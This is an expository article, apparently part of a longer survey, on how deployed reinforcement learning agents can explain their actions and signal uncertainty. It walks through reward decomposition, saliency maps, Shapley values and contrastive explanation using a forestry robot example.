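# How deployed reinforcement learning agents explain their actions and ask experts for help

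## Reinforcement learning agents, deployment and trust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It suits problems that require a long series of connected decisions, and engineers have used it to play board games, recommend films, steer balloons through the stratosphere and move robots. When an agent is deployed, the people who work with it have to decide how much to rely on it. The agent can help them by explaining the action it has chosen and by asking an expert (a person or system more competent in the situation at hand, though not infallible) when it is unsure.

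### States, actions and values

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number the designers use to score how well things are going. The agent chooses each action using a rule called the policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network.

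*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das et al., 2024), a survey, uses a forestry robot as its running example. The robot has to find its way to a target, cope with difficult terrain and interact with its operator and any bystanders. Suppose such a robot comes to a fork on its way to a stand of trees whose species it has to identify. It can take a short, steep track, take a long, flat one, or wait. The state is its camera and sensor readings at that moment. Reaching the stand earns a reward, and damage on the way brings a penalty.

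The agent's goal is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* now and follows its policy π afterwards. With the return written as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the action value is

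$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\;A_t=a\right]$$

Here R with the index t+1 is the reward for the coming step, and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives at the coming step, 9 if one step later, and 8.1 if two steps later. E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

At the fork, the robot's estimates (invented for illustration) are 6.0 for the steep track, 5.0 for the flat track and 0 for waiting. The policy selects the action with the highest estimate, so the robot takes the steep track uphill.

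The agent learns these numbers through many small corrections. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) describe the usual procedure in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The agent begins with no knowledge of how the environment responds or what is rewarded. It tries actions and records each step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Then it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Over many repetitions, value spreads back from rewarded steps to the steps that led to them. If only arrival at the stand is rewarded, value appears first on the last stretch of track, then on the stretch before it, and eventually at the fork.

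This is also why a trained policy doesn't include reasons for its actions. Once the steep track's value has settled at 6.0, no separate record remains of the episodes that produced it, only the network weights that turn sensor readings into three values. Sequeira and Gervasio write that the "why" gets lost while the policy converges. A typical trained agent does not reason about its future when it acts, and an important action may never have earned a reward of its own. An operator who wants to know why the robot went uphill can learn that 6.0 is more than 5.0, but not whether the difference reflects time saved or an overoptimistic guess about wet ground.

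Tools built for image classifiers only partly explain an agent's actions. Feature attribution, which scores how strongly each part of the input influenced the output, might show that the pixels of a slope drove the agent's choice of turn at a fork. But Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such a score does not show how the action serves the long-term goal or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Unlike a classifier's answer, a turn at a fork makes sense only in view of the rest of the trip, so methods for explaining agents have to recover some of that context from the values, rewards and inputs.

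### What changes at deployment

Deployment puts a trained policy to use in its intended environment, and learning usually stops then. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call the common practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance has slipped too far. AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol with a frozen policy, and frozen policies have controlled balloons and fusion reactors.

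Some agents keep learning after deployment. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day, updates its policy from users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. In 2021 Lyft deployed a system for matching drivers to riders that updates its value estimates from live outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical methods, treats learning during deployment as an ordinary part of applied work. Behdin and colleagues want it to become the norm wherever a deployed agent still receives a reward signal that people can trust. They argue that a frozen policy either decays or needs people to step in as the world changes, in reply to the objection that such a policy is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively.

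That reply is fair but limited. A bad decision in their two commercial examples leads to a rejected line of code or a longer wait for a car, while a forestry robot that learns by tipping over poses more serious risks. A robot that falls in a simulator can simply be reset, but a fall on a hillside can wreck the machine and perhaps injure someone. Retzlaff and colleagues observe that researchers have explored forest robots thoroughly in simulation, but concerns about robustness and security have kept real use rare. The robot at the fork therefore has a frozen policy.

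The situations an agent meets in deployment also differ from those it met in training, a difference called distribution shift. For example, someone who learned to drive in a dry city in summer experiences distribution shift when they drive in the mountains in January. The first icy bend is an out-of-distribution state, meaning a state unlike anything in training.

Robot builders face this problem because they commonly train a policy in simulation and then move it to hardware, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes. The change can be abrupt. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes two ways the simulator's value estimates can go wrong. Real ground may respond differently to a familiar action in a familiar state, and those responses may carry the robot into states it rarely saw in training. Neither would change the 6.0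 on the robot's display.

"Different from training" covers a lot, and Wibowo and colleagues break it down by the part of the interaction that has changed. For the forestry robot their five parts might look like this:

- The starting states change: the robot sets out from another depot.
- The observations change: mud covers half the lens.
- The implementation of the policy changes: the onboard computer runs a compressed copy of the network that sometimes picks another action.
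- The dynamics change: rain has softened the slope.
- The reward changes: the forest's owner now cares about damage to the soil.

In their experiments and in published benchmarks, the ranking of methods depended on which part changed, and no method was always best. None of the studies they selected for closer mapping tested a change in the observations or in the implementation of the policy. So an assurance that a robot is "robust to distribution shift" means little unless someone specifies the kind of shift. Behdin and colleagues also list the agent's own actions among the sources of change. For example, a robot that climbs the same track every day cuts ruts into it.

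### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty stems from chance. Even if you knew the coin was fair, you could not predict the next flip, and no amount of practice flips would change that. Epistemic uncertainty stems from lack of knowledge, and more evidence reduces it. After only a handful of flips, you do not know whether the coin is fair, but a person who had flipped it a thousand times would have a much better idea.

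A forester may well know whether this kind of soil will bear the robot's weight after three days of rain, but for the robot, whether a particular loose stone rolls under its wheel is close to a matter of chance. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes the aleatoric uncertainty in a reinforcement learning problem to random rewards, random transitions between states and randomness in the policy itself.

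The line between chance and lack of knowledge is less firm than the coin example suggests. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. With a sensor for loose stones, for example, the robot could predict some of what had seemed like chance. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, cites recent work that questions whether the two kinds can be cleanly separated in large models.

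The source of an agent's uncertainty matters when the agent can ask an expert for help. The forester can tell it about the soil but not about the stone, so a request triggered by chance alone takes up the expert's time for little benefit. For many other purposes the source hardly matters. The standard introduction, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), notes that an agent forced to decide may have no use for knowing where its uncertainty comes from.

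Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if the robot reports a 90% chance of reaching the top without slipping, about 90 of 100 such climbs should succeed. An action value, such as the 6.0, is an expected sum of rewards and does not measure confidence. It would be 6.0 whether it was based on ten thousand similar slopes or on two.

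### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trust" to mean several things that an operator at the fork needs to distinguish. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trustworthiness is what the automation can actually do. Reliance is the operator's behavior, in this case whether she lets the robot climb or takes the controls.

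In Lee and See's account, an operator's beliefs about the automation shape her attitude, which shapes her intention, but she acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. Her workload and her confidence in her own driving can both interfere. *Trust Us*, a paper that reconciles two widely cited definitions of trust, adds that people weigh their trust against perceived risk before they form the intention. An operator who trusts a robot may therefore still keep it away from a ravine.

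When trust exceeds capability, the result is misuse. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let her drift off course for 24 hours until she ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, the result is disuse, as with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Appropriate reliance lies between the two: following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. (Lee and See also speak of "calibration", but they mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability, which is separate from the calibration of the machine's own stated confidence.)

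An operator's overall level of trust can be correct and still be wrong for each situation. If the robot is excellent on flat ground and poor on wet slopes, an operator who trusts it "about 80%" everywhere will trust it too little on flat ground and too much on wet slopes. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that follows the particular function and moment. Such trust is hard to maintain. In the experiments they review, people who only had to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures, but people who also had other work, as a forestry operator does, caught fewer. The finding held for experienced pilots and for rare faults.

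Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, even though the pictures didn't improve the advice. An explanation on a robot's display could likewise raise trust without making the robot more trustworthy. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Their evidence comes from autopilots, process controllers and navigation aids rather than learned policies, but I see no reason in it to treat neural networks differently.

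### Four phases of human involvement

People shape an agent long before an operator uses it. Retzlaff and colleagues divide human involvement with an agent into four phases, each with its own requirements for explanations.

| Phase | What people do | What explanations need to offer | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Define the problem, the states, the actions and the reward | Comparison between versions of the model | Reinforcement learning experts |
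| Learning | Give feedback, advice and demonstrations | Language that domain experts understand | Domain experts, reinforcement learning experts |
| Evaluation | Probe limits and safety, decide on release | Summaries of behavior that scale to large models | Domain experts, reinforcement learning experts |
| Deployment | Set the goal and context of use, work with the agent | Speed, clarity and little distraction | End-users |

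The phases run in order, but the agent can return to an earlier one after evaluation. For the forestry robot, a domain expert might mark paths as passable or impassable during learning. During evaluation, testers would try the robot in different environments and deliberately enter a destination that it cannot reach.

Retzlaff and colleagues consider deployment the most demanding phase, because explanations then have to be faithful to the model and relevant to the task while requiring little computation and little of the user's attention. They want explanations in real time, since one that arrives several seconds late may describe a situation that has already passed. They also want users to be able to get explanations on demand and switch them off. Often it is enough for the agent to announce what it intends to do. If a robot displays its intended path, the operator can see where it is going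 and object, even without knowing the reason for the path.

They propose showing uncertainty with a warning light, like the one on a car's dashboard, that comes on when the agent's estimated uncertainty rises above a threshold. A check at startup would let the user confirm that the system is in order. They also propose that the robot work mostly on its own and ask for help "only when necessary", because depending too much on a human would defeat its purpose.

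These recommendations come from a position paper, not a trial, and Retzlaff and colleagues find few existing methods that suit deployment. They say this phase should focus on building user trust, which fits poorly with Lee and See's warning against seeking greater trust for its own sake. The warning light is the better part of the proposal because it is meant to lower the user's trust when the agent is outside what it has learned.

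At the fork, the operator would see an arrow pointing uphill, perhaps a line of text, and a light. Whether the light should be on depends on the threshold the designer sets, for which Retzlaff and colleagues give no rule. It also depends on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which they say existing methods provide only "to a certain degree".

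## Explaining an action by its values, rewards and inputs

The simplest explanation of an agent's action is that it had the highest value. For the robot at the fork, the display would show 6.0 for the steep track, 5.0 for the flat track and 0 for waiting. This is a local explanation, meaning it covers a single action in a single state. Its faithfulness (how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the action) is not in doubt, because the policy only compares those three numbers. But the operator learns very little from it. If the designer had doubled every reward, the values would be 12, 10 and 0, and the robot would drive exactly as before. The totals also don't show where the steep track's lead of 1.0 comes from.

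Researchers have tried to explain an action's estimated value in two ways. Some split it into the rewards it sums up, and others trace it back to the inputs that produced it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one stretch of behavior, or one action. It proposes its own classification because researchers have not agreed on one.

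### Reward decomposition

A designer often builds a reward out of several parts and adds them up before the agent receives them. In the video game Dota 2, for example, one reward function sums more than ten quantities, among them net worth, kills and deaths. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed keeping the parts separate so that people could see them. The designer lists the reward types *C*, the environment returns one number per type at every step, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type. Together these add up to the ordinary action value:

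$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q^{\pi}_{c}(s,a)$$

The agent still takes the action with the highest total, so its objective stays the same.

Suppose the robot's designer used three types of reward (the numbers are again invented). Time is the reward for reaching the stand, which counts for more the sooner the robot arrives. Wear is a penalty for strain on the machine, and tipping is a penalty for falling over.

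| Reward type | Steep track | Flat track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +9.0 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| Wear | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Tipping | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. Three rows are easy to read, but thirty would not be, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons that settle the matter. First add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, which for the steep track gives *d* = 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5. Then find the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds *d*. With Δ for the difference in each type,

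$$\text{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

A program can find this set by adding advantages, largest first, until the sum passes *d*. For the robot, it stops after one step because the time saved is worth 3.5, which is more than the *d* of 2.5, so the time saved is a sufficient reason by itself.

The method also selects which disadvantages to mention. It adds up the selected advantages, leaving out the smallest, and finds the fewest disadvantages that together exceed that sum. Every selected advantage is then needed to outweigh those disadvantages. The robot has only one selected advantage, so the sum is 0 and any single disadvantage would exceed it. In that case the method picks the largest, which is tipping. The display could read, "Steep track, to save time, despite a higher expected penalty for tipping."

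How the designer splits the reward affects the explanation. Suppose the +3.5 for time consisted of +2.0 for arriving earlier and +1.5 for saving battery charge. Neither exceeds 2.5 alone, so the explanation would need both. It would also need both drawbacks, since tipping at 1.8 does not exceed 2.0. This would double the length of the explanation without changing how the robot drives.

The table is more useful to the operator than the 6.0 because it shows where her own knowledge applies. The steep track scores only 1.0 higher, so if she thinks the expected penalty for tipping is nearer 4 than 2, she should send the robot along the flat track, but she has to work that out herself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier survey with the same main title as Saulières's, notes that such explanations may help laypeople see how rewards influence a policy but need further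 steps before anyone can act on them. One such step is separating likelihood from severity. Ignoring discounting, −2.0 could mean a 10% chance of a penalty of 20 or a 2% chance of a penalty of 100, and an operator standing below the slope would want to know which.

### Learning the separate values

The separate values are useful as an explanation only if they all describe the same future behavior. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, does not meet this condition because it updates the value for each reward type as if the agent would afterwards do whatever is best for that type alone. The time value would be calculated as if the robot rushed to the stand, and the tipping value as if it moved slowly and carefully. The robot could not do both on the same trip, so the sum of the values would be too high.

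Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted a rule from work on teams of agents. After each step to a new state *s′*, the agent first finds the action with the highest total value there, and then uses that same action to update every type:

$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s',a'),\qquad Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\right]$$

Here α sets the size of each correction. They proved that if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough, the total converges to the optimal value and each part to its correct share. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, so they relied on experiments for those.

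In one of these, an agent moved around a grid with cliffs, gold bars, a monster and treasure. The grid was small enough for them to compute the true values. The values learned with their rule ended up almost exactly right, while HRA's stayed far off. In the cell just below a treasure, the HRA agent kept pushing against a wall until the episode ended, when it should have gone up to collect the treasure. Its separate values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, so the gold value was higher for every other action, as if the agent could still collect the gold. But the treasure value was learned as if the agent would then come back for the treasure.

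Their other environment was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down gently. The decomposition exposed a problem with an agent that landed safely. Its decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, the extra hints designers add to speed up learning, such as a bonus for being near the landing pad. Even close to the ground, where the risk of a crash should have dominated, the minimal explanation consisted of speed and distance to the pad. In the HRA agent they also found large positive values for reward types that could only be penalties, an error that a single total would have hidden. They traced it to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which had produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified. These case studies are by the method's own inventors, and they show the method's usefulness to people who build agents rather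 than to operators.

A robot trained on a single combined reward has no separate values to display. Engineers could freeze its policy and estimate separate values by logging each type of reward on new trips, but these would describe the consequences of its choices rather than the numbers its network compared to make them. Decomposition also doesn't correct bad estimates. If the robot learned about tipping only on dry slopes, the display won't show that the −2.0 is less reliable after three days of rain.

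### Saliency maps

To find out whether the network responded to the rain at all, an engineer has to look at its inputs. A saliency map is a feature attribution shown as colors on an image. The method of Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, is to blur a small spot in the image, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. With *I* for the current frame, the blurred version is

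$$\Phi(I,i,j)=I\odot\bigl(1-M(i,j)\bigr)+A(I)\odot M(i,j)$$

where *A(I)* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, *M(i,j)* is a mask that is strongest at pixel (*i*, *j*) and fades out around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the spot is then

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl\|\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j))\bigr\|^{2}$$

where π with the index *u* stands for the network's raw scores for all the actions. Repeating this for every fifth pixel across and down gives a map of the frame. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because it removes detail while adding little. A gray square, the older choice, brings in a color and edges of its own, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to what it covers.

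For example, suppose the robot's three values serve as its raw scores. Blurring a wet patch on the steep track lowers that track's value from 6.0 to 4.5 and leaves the others alone, so the saliency is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125. The flat track now has the highest value, so the robot's choice depended on the patch. Blurring the sky lowers all three values by 1.5, perhaps because the network has learned that trips go better in good light. The saliency is three times as high, 3.375, which makes the sky the brightest region on the map, even though the robot would still turn uphill with the sky blurred.

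The problem arises because an action value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. A later method, SARFA (Puri and colleagues, 2020), is designed to isolate the action. It converts the values into shares that add up to 1, with the standard softmax function, and measures how far the chosen action's share falls. Blurring the wet patch cuts the steep track's share from 73% to 38%. Blurring the sky lowers all the values by the same amount, so the shares don't change and the sky's SARFA score is 0. The method also takes into account whether the blur changed the balance among the other actions.

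*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tests five such methods in two ways on agents for four Atari games, with 1,000 states from each game. One test, a sanity check, replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A map that hardly changes depends little on what the network learned. Greydanus and colleagues' method did poorly at the output layer, which influences the decision most directly. When Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action instead of all actions, the problem largely went away.

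In the other test, they covered the whole image and uncovered it about 1.2% at a time, starting with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. No method did well throughout. With a black cover, SARFA was best at finding the pixels that mattered for the choice of action in three of the four games. In Pac-Man it scored 1.7, compared with 0.06 for a random map. A method that slides a black square over the image was better at finding the pixels that mattered for the value of the situation. With random noise as the cover, random maps beat all five methods in two games on the measure for the choice of action. Changing the perturbation inside SARFA and the sliding-square method improved their results with noise, but their results with a black cover then fell to about the level of a random map. So a map shows how sensitive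 the network is to one way of hiding parts of the image.

Each map took up to three seconds to compute in the tested settings, because it requires many runs of the network. That is acceptable in a laboratory but slow for a robot already moving uphill.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) combines saliency with reward decomposition. It computes a separate map for each reward type, since the network may depend on different parts of the image for each. For the robot, one map would show which parts affected the time value and another which parts affected the tipping value. If the wet patch were not highlighted on the tipping map, the operator would have good reason to doubt the −2.0.

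### Untested stories

People who find that an agent's output is sensitive to a region of its input usually go on to say why. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent that won over 95% of its games of Pong, often with a shot that the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency map was bright around the agent's own paddle and almost dark everywhere else, even at the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and opponent, and that it had overfitted to that one opponent.

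They may be right, but the map could have another explanation. Their agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. The network could have worked out the ball's position from memory, so the ball would be dark on the map even if the agent depended on knowing where it was. A match against an opponent that moved differently would have tested overfitting better than the map.

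Atrey, Clary and Jensen made the general objection in their 2020 paper *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They treated readings of saliency maps as hypotheses about an agent and ran experiments to check them. In their view, a reading becomes an explanation only after it has passed a test. Suppose the robot's map is bright around a fallen branch beside the steep track, and the operator concludes that the robot is avoiding the branch. She could test this by dragging the branch away and seeing whether the robot takes a different path.

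Saliency maps have passed tests in which the researchers knew the right answer. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with a few extra pixels that encoded the move a strong player would make. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. Both kinds played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, because the maps for agents given the encoded moves were bright at the extra pixels. This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut when there is one, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of an agent whose shortcuts nobody planted.

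Maps have also led people to facts they could confirm by other means. Greydanus and colleagues had an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and its map showed little response to the ghosts. They therefore checked the rewards and found that the agent received 0, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen recommend using maps this way, to form a suspicion and then test it against other evidence.

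Huber and colleagues reply on different grounds, objecting that Atrey, Clary and Jensen had to inspect maps by hand both to form and to check their hypotheses. They offer their own automatic tests, which need no human reader. These tests can show that the highlighted pixels influence the output, but they don't test the operator's theory about the branch, so they don't answer Atrey, Clary and Jensen's objection on that point.

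### Shapley values

Hiding one region at a time can also miss inputs that matter. If two signs carry the same warning, hiding either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. For example, suppose two parties in a parliament have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and no party can do so alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in seats.

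For an agent, the players are features, the separate numbers that make up the state. Let *v(C)* be the agent's output when only the features in the set *C* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i*, out of a full set *F*, is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

Feature *i*'s share is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. This is the only way to divide the change that meets a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the whole change, and a feature that never changes the output must have a share of zero.

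Suppose the robot has two pieces of information at the fork, the lengths of the tracks and the state of the ground, and takes the steep track with certainty. It would take that track 80% of the time with only the lengths, 60% with only the state of the ground, and 50% with neither. The lengths' share is ½[(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.35, and the ground's share is ½[(0.6 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.15. The two shares add up to 0.5, which is how much having both pieces of information raises the probability.

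The credit each input gets depends on what the agent would do without some of its inputs, which a trained policy doesn't specify. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a car that turns right at a road sign showing a direction and a distance. Two versions of the car behave identically on the road, where they see the whole sign. One uses only the direction and guesses when it can't see it, so the direction gets all the credit, 0.5. The other would turn right on seeing either the direction or the distance, so each gets 0.25.

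Their own solution is to average the policy over all the states that share the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

$$\tilde{\pi}^{a}_{s}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

This weighted average avoids combinations that never occur, such as heavy rain on dry ground. But if dark skies and wet ground always occur together, the sky gets credit even when the network doesn't use it, because the sky provides information about the ground. The alternative is to fill in the missing features as though they were independent. A feature that the network doesn't use then always gets zero credit, but the calculation includes impossible situations. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the weighted average, and they note that others have argued for the alternative. The alternative better suits an operator who wants to know whether the robot's camera view of the sky affects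 its steering.

A more basic choice is which output to divide among the inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, show that earlier work often explained something other than what it seemed to explain. In a small grid where the best move is north from every square, dividing up the agent's action value gave one coordinate a Shapley value of −0.5. Yet if that coordinate were hidden, the agent would still go north and collect the same return. The −0.5 described how the coordinate helps predict the return, not how the agent earns it. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return never varies and every square gets zero, even when the player must immediately block two of the opponent's marks.

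They therefore explain behavior, predictions and outcomes separately. Behavior is the probability of an action, a prediction is an estimate of the return, and an outcome is the return the agent actually gets. To explain an outcome, they hide features in the current state only, let the agent act on the remaining features, and have it follow its normal policy afterwards. In the robot's case, if the values of 6.0 and 5.0 are correct, the lengths of the tracks contribute 0.35 to the probability of climbing and also 0.35 to the return, because the tracks differ in value by 1.0. If the flat track were worth 5.9, the lengths would still contribute 0.35 to behavior but only 0.035 to the return. An operator who saw only the contribution to behavior would think the lengths mattered far more to the return than they did.

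Some features contribute negatively to the outcome. In a taxi simulation, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the return, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location would tend to drive to the wrong place. Beechey and colleagues caution that a Shapley value measures only how much a feature contributed, and that any theory about why needs a separate test. The same caution applies to saliency maps.

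The amount of computation is a serious obstacle because the calculation covers every subset of features. Two features have 4 subsets, 16 have 65,536 and 30 have over a billion. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate what the agent would do with missing features and another to predict the Shapley values directly, so that most of the computation happens before deployment. They prove that an ideally trained version gives exact answers, but only for states that the policy visits. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply at a fork unlike any in training, where the operator most needs an explanation.

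Camera images have too many pixels even for this approach to be convenient. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compress each set of game frames into 16 numbers and attribute the agent's choice to those. This makes the calculation manageable, but the numbers come from a neural network and have no names. If the seventh number contributed most, that would mean nothing to the forester until someone worked out what it stood for. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, and its attributions were close to zero. That is correct, since no feature changed what the agent did, but it means that a badly broken agent can have tiny attributions.

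### Choosing which actions to explain

A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, and nobody will read an explanation of each. A common way to find the ones that matter is to score each state by the difference between its highest and lowest action values:

$$I(s)=\max_{a}Q(s,a)-\min_{a}Q(s,a)$$

A high score means that a bad choice in that state would lose the agent a lot of reward. In 2018 Dan Amir and Ofra Amir used this score in HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that monitors an agent as it acts and keeps short clips around the highest-scoring states. Important moments often resemble one another, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also requires the clips to differ.

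The score depends on which actions the designer includes. The fork scores 6.0 − 0 = 6.0 if waiting is included and 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0 if it isn't. At a junction on level ground, the two tracks are worth 8.0 and 7.9, and waiting is worth 0. With waiting included, the junction scores 8.0 and outranks the fork, even though either track would do. Without waiting, it scores 0.1, well below the fork. If every state offers one useless action, the score mostly measures how good the state is.

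The score also depends on what "wait" means. A value of 0 makes sense if a robot that waits then stays put for the rest of the trip. If it only pauses for one step and then climbs, the value should be about 0.9 × 6.0 = 5.4, and the fork's score returns to 1.0 even with waiting on the list. An alternative score is the gap between the two best actions, which is 1.0 at the fork whether or not the list includes a wait worth 0. But that gap would be zero on a narrow ridge with two equally safe ways forward and a fatal drop to one side, which an operator would certainly want to see.

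Huber and colleagues found another weakness when they tried to use ten game states in place of 1,000. They ranked 28 settings of a saliency method on each small set and compared the result with the ranking from all 1,000 states. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did well only when they required it to choose very different states. With a looser requirement, its selections did worse than random ones. A summary of the most important moments may therefore not be a fair sample of what the agent does, and an operator who judged the robot by its steepest climbs could misjudge its ordinary work.

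Another option is to give people a readable approximation of the whole policy. Saulières lists 54 works in which researchers build a readable policy from the start, such as a set of rules or a decision tree, and 34 in which they fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy. Qian and colleagues take the second approach, fitting a simple model to a record of what the agent does over 1,000 games. Decision trees generally worked better than the two kinds of regression they tried. Such a substitute is informative about the agent only where the two agree.

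State importance also depends on the agent's own estimates. If the robot has badly underestimated the danger of a slope, the slope may get a low score and be left out of the summary. Sequeira and Gervasio's interestingness elements use more than the spread of values. They include very common or very rare situations from the agent's history, action choices with high or low certainty, and points where the value reached a local high or low. Rarity is especially helpful here because it is based on visit counts rather than value estimates, so a slope that the robot had met only twice would stand out even if its values looked ordinary.

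## Explaining why one action was chosen over another

An operator who sees the robot turn uphill probably expected something else and will want to know why it didn't take the flat track. Most requests for an explanation have this form. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. An answer to this kind of question is called a contrastive explanation.

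Whether an answer is useful depends on the foil. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. Similarly, "to reach the stand" is a true but useless answer to the operator's question, because both tracks lead there.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If a program labels a bird a crow rather than a magpie, its explanation should cite the color and leave out the beak and feathers, which magpies also have. So contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones. The rule also implies that giving two complete explanations side by side is not enough, because the reader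 still has to find the difference.

People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did it go up there?" could mean "instead of taking the flat track" or "instead of waiting for me". Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how listeners infer the foil, using 15 short scenarios and 200 participants. One group chose the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly (0.82) with another group's judgments of what could have happened instead, and less strongly with judgments of what was most similar to the event (0.62) or what might happen next (0.58). On the same task, GPT-5.2's most frequent choice matched people's in 10 of the 15 scenarios, and a small model's matched in 5. A robot's display can avoid this guesswork by letting the operator tap the track she had expected.

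Even with the foil settled, answering "Why not the flat track?" requires some model of a trip that never happened. If she had asked why the robot took the steep track today but the flat one yesterday, an engineer could compare two recorded trips. Reward decomposition models the missing trip in terms of expected rewards. The methods below use causes, altered situations, simulated trips and the influence of each source of reward.

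### Causal graphs

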